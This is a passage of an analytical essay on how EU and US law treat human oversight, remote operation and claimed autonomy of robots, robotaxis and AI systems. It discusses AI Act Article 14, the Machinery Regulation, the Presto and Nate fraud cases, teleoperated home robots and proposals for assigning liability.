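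The article also doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee. A regulator could try to derive a limit from the word "effectively", or from the requirement that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and someone watching 40 robots arguably lacks support. These arguments seem reasonable to me, but a company planning a control room can't use them to work out a specific limit.

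In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a commentator named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is checking it. The complaint is more about how people use the rule than about its text, which at least lists what the human must be able to do.

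### The new dates, and the machines that Article 14 misses

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The July amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the dates mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not ready on time. The standards could eventually include figures for delay or workload, though Article 14 doesn't require them to.

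Systems already on the market before these dates mostly don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. New systems for public authorities probably have to comply earlier. Cooley doesn't explicitly limit the 2030 deadline to existing systems, but mentions it in a paragraph about them.

Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to most of the vehicles and weapons discussed so far. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Cars, civil aircraft and ships' equipment have their own product laws, and for these the Act mostly requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when writing further rules. The Act still covers medical devices directly, so a surgical robot with a high-risk AI component would have to meet Article 14 from August 2028.

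The July amendment also moved machinery out of direct coverage, so that manufacturers wouldn't have to comply with two overlapping laws. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The AI oversight rules for the hospital's robot would therefore come from that regulation.

### The Machinery Regulation's remote supervisor

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives the same date as the cut-off for selling new products under the old rules. The regulation covers machines with moving parts and a drive system, such as forklifts and quarry loaders, whether or not they contain AI, so it applies even to a purely remote-controlled loader that falls outside the AI Act.

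Its safety annex treats remote control and autonomy separately. A person who guides a machine by remote control is its driver, and the machine must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time. The annex therefore requires the onboard timer that any remotely driven machine needs, but the manufacturer chooses how long it runs.

Autonomous mobile machinery is machinery with a mode in which it ensures its own essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, it needs a "supervisory function", which lets a person check on it remotely from time to time. The main rules are these:

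- The supervisor must get a full and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
- The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- The supervisor may do so only while able to see the machine's surroundings, directly or by camera, and while its protective devices are working.
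- If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not operate.

This is much more specific than Article 14 about what a remote person sees and does, and it distinguishes a supervisor from a driver. If an autonomous loader gets stuck behind a fallen rock, the supervisor can't use this function to drive it round the rock and resume work. To allow that, the manufacturer would have to provide a separate remote-control mode that meets the rules for drivers.

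The last rule is stricter than IMO's code for ships, but stopping is usually the better choice for a loader because it can sit idle in a quarry at little risk to anyone.

As with Germany's technical supervisor, the weak point is the alert. If the loader misclassifies a kneeling surveyor as a boulder, it may send no alert, and a supervisor who looks at the screen ten minutes later will be too late to help. The control system must carry out the safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order, so the surveyor's protection comes mainly from the machine.

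The regulation sets no maximum delay and no maximum number of machines per supervisor, the same two gaps as in Article 14. The supervisory function has to be active on every machine, but one person could use it to supervise 20 machines at once. The Commission will also have to reconcile the two laws, because Article 14 calls for overseers to be able to override or reverse what the AI does, while the supervisory function restricts them to a few simple orders.

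### Presto: a measure that left out the remote workers

Presto Automation, a California company, sold a voice system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, found otherwise. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology worked like this:

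1. The customer spoke, and software turned the speech into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker, who might be in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech for the customer.

This version needed a worker for every order. In a more advanced version that Presto piloted from June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of the orders.

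Presto had meanwhile reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but even by its own measure, the average across restaurants using its technology turned out to be 85%. That measure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in entirely by somebody in Manila was recorded as having no intervention. The word "driverless" can mislead in the same way when somebody is driving the vehicle remotely.

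Presto had also claimed "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer. It had not verified these rates, which came from a system that another company, Hi Auto, owned and ran.

In January 2023 one executive warned colleagues that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, because software did recognise the speech. Presto could therefore truthfully say that it used AI, and the speech recognition would very likely be an AI system under the EU's definition. The false claim was about how much of the job the software did, which nobody could learn from being told that Presto used AI or that its software was an AI system.

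Cost is probably why an investor should care whether software or a person takes the order, even if the customer gets the right burger. Software can take orders at another thousand restaurants fairly cheaply, but a company that needs a person for each order has to keep hiring.

Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. After considering Presto's finances and cooperation, the SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again. The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability, notes that there was no civil penalty. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital bought Presto's assets in December 2024, invested $18 million and renamed the business.

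### Nate: an alleged automation rate of zero

Nate was a shopping app. When a user pressed "buy" on a pair of trainers, Nate's AI was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and complete the purchase on the shop's website. In April 2025 the SEC sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, so what follows is the government's account.

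In February 2020, a potential investor asked how often a human needed to get involved. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) quotes Saniger's answer that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most. It alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising about $34 million more, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

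Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations, while investors tried the app. He allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those orders quickly. A successful test purchase was therefore no evidence of automation. To check for it, an investor would have needed the logs or a few hundred simultaneous orders from unfamiliar accounts.

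*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines and says that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, telling employees that the figure was a trade secret. Waymo gave the same reason for not telling Senator Markey how often its cars request help. An outsider can't check a claim of autonomy without some such figure, though secrecy isn't evidence of fraud and Waymo does disclose that it has remote staff.

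Nate automated a significant share of purchases from autumn 2021, using simpler programs known as bots. The SEC says the bots worked only on websites they had been trained on, and that Saniger had earlier told investors that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design. After a news article questioned the technology in June 2022, he reportedly maintained that humans completed purchases only in certain "edge cases". That would describe remote assistance, but if the allegations are true, Nate's system was closer to remote control of a web browser for most of the company's existence.

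Nate raised more than $42 million and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger is free on a $250,000 bond and is allowed to live in Spain. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client note published in June by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as at an early stage, with a status conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. The firm considers this the first case about false AI claims to head towards a trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would help show how large a gap between claimed and actual automation a jury regards as fraud, though this would be an easy case if prosecutors can prove that the automation rate was near zero.

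### What customers have a right to know

Both American cases are about investors. Nate's users had a different reason to object, because the contractors who completed purchases by hand must have seen at least what users bought and where they lived. Neither the SEC's complaint nor the criminal charges address this.

Article 50 of the AI Act generally requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and Cooley confirms that this duty kept its start date of 2 August 2026. The article does not require a company to disclose that a person is behind something it presents as AI. A European drive-through using Presto's system might have to tell customers that the voice is synthetic, but could leave out that a worker is typing the order, unless consumer or data protection law required more.

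### A stranger operating a robot at home

Home robots make that gap more serious, because they carry cameras into bedrooms. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X opened orders for its $20,000 humanoid robot, NEO. It told buyers that NEO would do some chores by itself and that they could schedule a 1X employee to operate it remotely for chores it hadn't learned. 1X said that employees would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the video. These terms may have changed since.

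So 1X's buyers could know about the remote staff before they paid, which is a large difference from Nate. But an owner's approval doesn't cover everyone in the house. A cleaner, a visiting friend or a teenager may assume that the robot emptying the dishwasher is working on its own, and behave as if nobody is watching. A coloured light that shows when somebody is connected helps only people who know what it means.

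A remote operator may also do things with what they see that navigation software isn't designed to do, such as recognise a neighbour, remember where the jewellery is, or read a letter on the table. They could also open a drawer with the robot's hands. If they work in another country, the local police may find them as hard to reach as a careless remote driver abroad.

A robot can compromise privacy even when no one operates it remotely. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers in Venezuela had posted online images from test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet. The workers were labelling the images to train the software, and nobody had been steering the vacuum cleaners. A promise that no one will operate a robot remotely therefore does little to protect privacy unless it also covers who may look at the recordings.

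Some privacy measures conflict with safety. A remote operator who can't see faces can still wash up, but heavy blurring might hide a toddler's hand beside a hot pan. Putting the kitchen off limits would protect privacy there, but the washing-up wouldn't get done. Software that runs entirely inside the robot could use the full picture without showing it to anyone. That is an advantage of autonomy in a home, provided the software is good enough to work safely near hazards like a hot pan.

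European law doesn't deal with these sessions specifically. NEO would presumably count as an AI system under the AI Act even while a person operates it, because it is also designed to work autonomously, but household chores aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Machinery Regulation exempts many household appliances, and it is unclear whether a humanoid robot counts as a household appliance. Data protection law applies whether a person or software views the data, and it requires the company to explain who receives the data and whether it leaves the EU.

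An owner would learn more from a log of each session that listed the time, the operator's location and the rooms visible on camera. Waymo and Tesla already record what their remote staff do with a car, so keeping a similar record for a home robot shouldn't be hard.

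## Should the distinction carry legal weight? The arguments

Lawyers and engineers disagree about how far the law should distinguish a person steering a machine remotely from software steering it with human help. Some defend a sharp line. Others would define several remote jobs, regulate all safety-related remote work together, treat claims of human control with suspicion, or rely on existing law. Most of the debate is about robotaxis, because their remote staff often do something between driving and watching.

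### The case for a sharp line

A person who steers a machine can take a test, hold a licence and face prosecution for carelessness. Punishing software would achieve nothing, so regulators have to test it as a product and hold a company responsible for it. A single set of duties would suit neither, because an eyesight test is useless for software and simulated miles can't show whether a remote driver is drunk on a given night.

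A clear distinction also simplifies some injury claims. In Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, the commentator Gallun explains that if a statute makes the remote driver the legal operator, ordinary negligence law mostly applies. The injured person must show that the driver failed to take reasonable care, and the employer is liable for its employee. Gallun adds that the law on remote assistance remains unclear where a statute makes the driving system itself the driver.

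The robotaxi industry does not classify its remote assistants as drivers. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* quotes 2023 guidance from an industry consortium, under which remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as driving. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares a remote assistant to the dispatcher a taxi driver radios in an ambiguous situation, who would not be considered a second driver.

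The taxi comparison works only up to a point. A taxi driver who runs a red light on bad advice is still responsible, because the driver could see the light. A robotaxi requests help with a light because its software can't identify the colour confidently enough, and the software owes no legal duty of care. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* cites a Forbes report that a Waymo car went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote worker gave it a wrong command. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported.

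Koopman also argues that recognising a traffic light is part of the driving task. SAE's definition of that task includes watching the road, yet SAE classes a worker who identifies an empty bag as an assistant. The industry's distinction is therefore less clear than it looks, even in the standard that companies cite for it.

### The trolley that changes only its job titles

Critics of a sharp line argue that control comes in degrees. Jones, in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), wrote that people and machines depend on each other, that humans will always be involved somewhere, and that lawmakers should start from this interdependence. Koopman makes the point with an imaginary trolley that follows a guide wire, so that the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights:

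1. A driver on board works the accelerator and brake.
2. The driver moves to a remote desk with the same pedals and a video feed.
3. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software stops and starts the trolley while the remote driver watches for its mistakes.
5. The software also displays a question when it is unsure whether a light is red or green.
6. The software improves, and the remote driver now connects only to answer that question.
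7. The company renames the remote driver a "remote assistant".

In every version, a person who presses "go" at a red light can make the trolley hit someone. The last step changes neither the machine nor the work. Koopman adds a variation in which the button press passes through machine-learning software before reaching the motors, so the company can say that the software makes every driving decision.

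This argument is convincing about the change of title but less so about the step before it, because once the person stops watching between questions, nobody can fairly blame them for missing a hazard then. A gradual series also doesn't prove that its two ends are alike, and the law often draws lines on gradual scales, as it does with blood alcohol. This line would be harder to enforce, though, because it would depend on job descriptions that companies write themselves rather than on something a police officer can measure.

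Companies may have a financial reason to prefer the word "assistant". If nobody was driving, a victim may have to argue that the product was defective, which can mean paying experts to examine its software. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Koopman calls such a case much more expensive and much harder to win than a negligence claim. He goes too far when he writes that companies are immune to negligence suits over their technology, since a company can itself be negligent, for instance by training its staff badly. But a victim would find it easier to prove that somebody misread a traffic light than that the company's training was inadequate.

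A robotaxi company benefits if the law doesn't treat its employee as the driver, but a carmaker benefits if the law does treat its customer as the driver. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a finding by American regulators that in 16 crashes Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, and suggests that Tesla may have intended the human to take the blame. The timing alone doesn't prove a motive, because software that recognises danger too late would produce the same pattern.

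### Six jobs instead of two

Koopman would replace the pair of driver and assistant with six roles. A person may perform any of them on site or remotely.

| Role | What the person does | What they are responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the movement, such as steering | The same care as an ordinary driver |
| Supervisor | Watches the software and intervenes | Noticing danger even if the machine sends no alert |
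| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a proposed action | Taking care over that decision |
| Responder | Deals with a crash, a stuck machine or another open-ended problem | Reasonable decisions, made in time |
| Standby | Waits to take on another role | Staying alert enough to respond when needed |
| Maintainer | Charges, checks and repairs the machine | Following procedures and diagnosing faults correctly |

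The most useful boundary is between supervisor and decider, because it depends on who or what is supposed to notice a problem. A supervisor has to notice it personally, while a decider relies on the software to notice it and send a request. A regulator could check this fairly easily by finding out whether workers see a live feed before any request arrives and what they are instructed to do with it.

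Under this scheme, the agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was a decider, who had a duty to look carefully at the bus but not to watch the car all morning. "Decider" seems to describe the job more fairly than "driver" or "assistant".

It also helps with statements such as Waymo's claim at a Senate hearing that its vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. A head chef is in charge of dinner even if another cook makes a mistake in preparing it.

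Six roles create more boundaries to argue about than two. A worker might approve a crossing, work out how to free the robot when it gets stuck, and then steer it off the road, passing through three roles in a minute. An investigator would need a log precise enough to show which role applied when the accident happened. Koopman also leaves most details of liability for later and doesn't say what licence a decider should hold. Companies could still choose the label with the least responsibility, but they would gain less from doing so because every role carries some responsibility for safety.

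### Regulating the remote work itself

The law professor Matthew Wansley would put advisers and remote drivers in one category. The abstract of his forthcoming essay, reproduced in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (Solum, 2026), calls them all "remote facilitators". They can affect how a vehicle moves without touching its controls, and some steer and brake in real time. Wansley considers both kinds of work safety-critical, because a poor connection, a surge of requests, a misunderstanding or tiredness can undermine either.

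Wansley wants regulators to uncover unreasonable risks before they cause accidents and to let companies decide how to manage them. He proposes three tools, which might work like this:

- **Adversarial audits.** Testers try to make the system fail, perhaps by sending remote staff pictures of a school bus with one warning light hidden and counting the wrong answers.
- **Emergency simulations.** A company shows what happens when hundreds of vehicles request help at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout.
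- **Emergency geofencing.** Vehicles stay out of a defined area, such as the streets around a large fire.

The companies refused to give Senator Markey's office the number of requests for help, but an audit could reveal more than that number would. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that counting requests can do harm, because if managers want fewer of them, engineers may tune the software to carry on when it should stop and get help. An auditor can instead put the vehicle in a confusing situation and see whether it requests help.

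Wansley's approach fits well with Bryant Walker Smith's. Smith told the Irish Times (*Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, 2025) that companies should have to explain exactly what they do and why they think it is safe. This requirement would apply whatever a company called its staff.

The single category is narrower than California's "remote operations support", which also covers people who answer passengers' questions. But auditors would still have to separate steering from advice when designing tests, since delay matters far more for steering. Audits also miss rare mistakes. If staff give a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching one. An audit also doesn't determine who pays when somebody gets hurt.

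### How a person takes the blame without having control

Some scholars worry less about where the line falls than about people who are in control only on paper. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and who thereby protects the reputation of the technology. It tends to develop like this:

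1. Software does the routine work, so the person gets less practice and pays less attention.
2. When the software can't cope, it hands the problem over, often with little time and poor information.
3. The person makes a mistake or reacts too late.
4. Journalists and officials focus on that mistake because it is the last human action before the accident.
5. The software handed over as its designers intended, so it appears to have worked. The people who designed the system or decided how to staff it attract less attention.

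Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

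Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports still focused on the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which made it difficult to conclude that the handover itself had failed.

A person in a moral crumple zone can still deserve some blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever the system was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors never charged the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. There was evidence that she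 had been streaming a television show, so she deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people do badly.

Operators don't always take the blame, either. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered nothing. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish's cases are too few to show how often operators take unfair blame, and she writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability.

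Crootof and colleagues apply the idea to law. They would hold a person responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to fire, but little information and about a minute to decide. Without those conditions, a human may be only what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge".

Lawmakers create such jobs partly because they fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They assume that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. The pair may instead combine human slowness with the machine's rigidity, and make handover mistakes that neither would make alone.

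They propose that lawmakers specify what the human is there to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing the system down, explaining decisions and protecting jobs. A person in a "stand-in" role is there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risk. Hawley's "warm body" at Patriot's controls was a stand-in.

They also want regulators to examine the whole system, as American railway rules do. Those rules require designers of automatic train controls to give operators adequate warning before they need to act, and feedback on what the automation did and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that others can check them later. This takes an expert agency and a lot of paperwork, which may be excessive for a machine that can do little harm.

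Green (2021), who is more sceptical, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies then let agencies and software vendors blame errors on the frontline workers who were supposed to catch them. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the promised oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval.

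Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that lawmakers are too quick to require a human despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as transport and health care. If a human overseer adds little, one option is to remove the overseer. Comparing the same system with and without an overseer could settle part of her disagreement with Green, though the result for a robotaxi might not hold for a benefits office.

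Suspicion of oversight can also go too far. If every operator is seen as a potential scapegoat, a careless one has a ready excuse. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) suggests instead that the law assign responsibility according to how much influence each arrangement gives a person. This brings back a version of the distinction between steering and approving, based on what a person can change rather than on their job title.

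### Leaving it to existing law

Another view is that autonomy needs no legal category of its own, because courts already deal with careless employees, defective products and badly run companies. Crootof and colleagues cite Rebecca Krystosek, who argued in 2017 that nobody should escape liability merely because an algorithm, rather than a person, caused the harm. A more practical argument is that special categories become outdated quickly. The IMO's four degrees of autonomy for ships lasted only about eight years.

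Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, show how ordinary negligence law might cover software. A court would treat the car as if it had a "Computer Driver" and compare its behaviour with that of an attentive, unimpaired human. If the car ran a red light that such a human would have stopped for, the Computer Driver was negligent. The victim wouldn't have to find the faulty line of code, and it would matter much less whether the software or a remote adviser had misread the light.

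This is probably the best answer to the worry that companies will pick convenient labels, but it requires lawmakers or courts to invent a driver, so it gives little support to leaving the law alone. It is also an awkward standard for mistakes that no human would make. Software might be safer than people overall and still occasionally brake hard for a shadow. The company would have to pay for the resulting crash, which seems reasonable as a cost of running the fleet, but the verdict would be a poor guide to whether the software was good enough to use.

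Existing law also has unintended effects. Crootof and colleagues point out that fear of liability may encourage carmakers to return control to a human in an emergency, which is the most dangerous time to do so. A negligence claim begins only after somebody gets hurt, so it can't replace testing the remote driver's eyesight or the car's connection beforehand.

### Forty delivery robots

Suppose one remote operator is responsible for 40 pavement delivery robots. Together they send her a request every 30 seconds on average, and she takes about 20 seconds to answer each. One robot stops at a corner with two pedestrian signals and sends her a picture and a request to cross. She sees a green signal, which belongs to the other crossing, and approves. The robot detects nothing in its path and sets off. A moped rider with a green light brakes, falls and breaks her leg.

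If the law drew a sharp line between teleoperation and autonomy, the operator would not count as driving, because she never steered. The rider might then have to prove that the robot was defective, even though it responded to the operator's wrong answer as its designers intended. If the operator had steered the robot into the road with a joystick, the rider could have claimed for her carelessness, and her employer would have been liable. A supporter of the line could avoid this odd result by proposing that the company pay in both cases, as German law requires of the keepers of cars. The line would then affect the operator's training and punishment but not the rider's compensation.

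In Koopman's scheme, the operator is a decider who has a duty to check which signal applied. He would hold her and her employer accountable, and he wouldn't make the rider work out whether the person or the product was at fault. But he thinks it's unjust to scapegoat someone whose job made a mistake inevitable. His roles would cause trouble for the company if it had advertised her as the robots' supervisor. A supervisor has to notice problems that the robots don't report, and with 40 robots, she has at most 90 seconds an hour for each.

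Wansley's audit might have caught the problem earlier. If testers had included corners with two signals and found that operators misread three pictures in 100, the company would have had to respond. It could have marked the relevant signal on the screen, hired more people or kept its robots away from such corners. This might have prevented the rider's broken leg, but the audit wouldn't help her get compensation for it.

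Crootof and colleagues' four conditions give a mixed result. The operator had the power to stop the robot, and presumably the judgement to read a signal. Her information was poor, because the picture didn't show which signal applied. Only the queue limited her time, forcing her to answer in 20 seconds. If requests arrive at random and the time she takes to answer varies randomly, robots wait about 40 seconds on average before she looks at them. If she averaged 25 seconds per answer, the wait would rise to just over two minutes. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that people who review automated decisions on Gmail accounts also have many cases and a tight schedule.

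So most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the screen and set the workload. She would deserve more of it if she had been watching football on her phone. Even though her job is badly designed, removing her would cause more accidents if the robots' software alone misread one signal in 50 and she misread one in 1,000.

Under existing law, the rider could sue the employer for the operator's negligence, or for giving the operator too many robots. If a Computer Driver had been in control, the rider would only have to show that an attentive person wouldn't have crossed. But Koopman and Widen wrote their rule for road vehicles, and some US states treat delivery robots on pavements and crossings as pedestrians. A court there would first have to decide whether to compare the robot with a careful driver or a careful person pushing a trolley. Either would have waited for the right signal, so the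 rider should win in this case.
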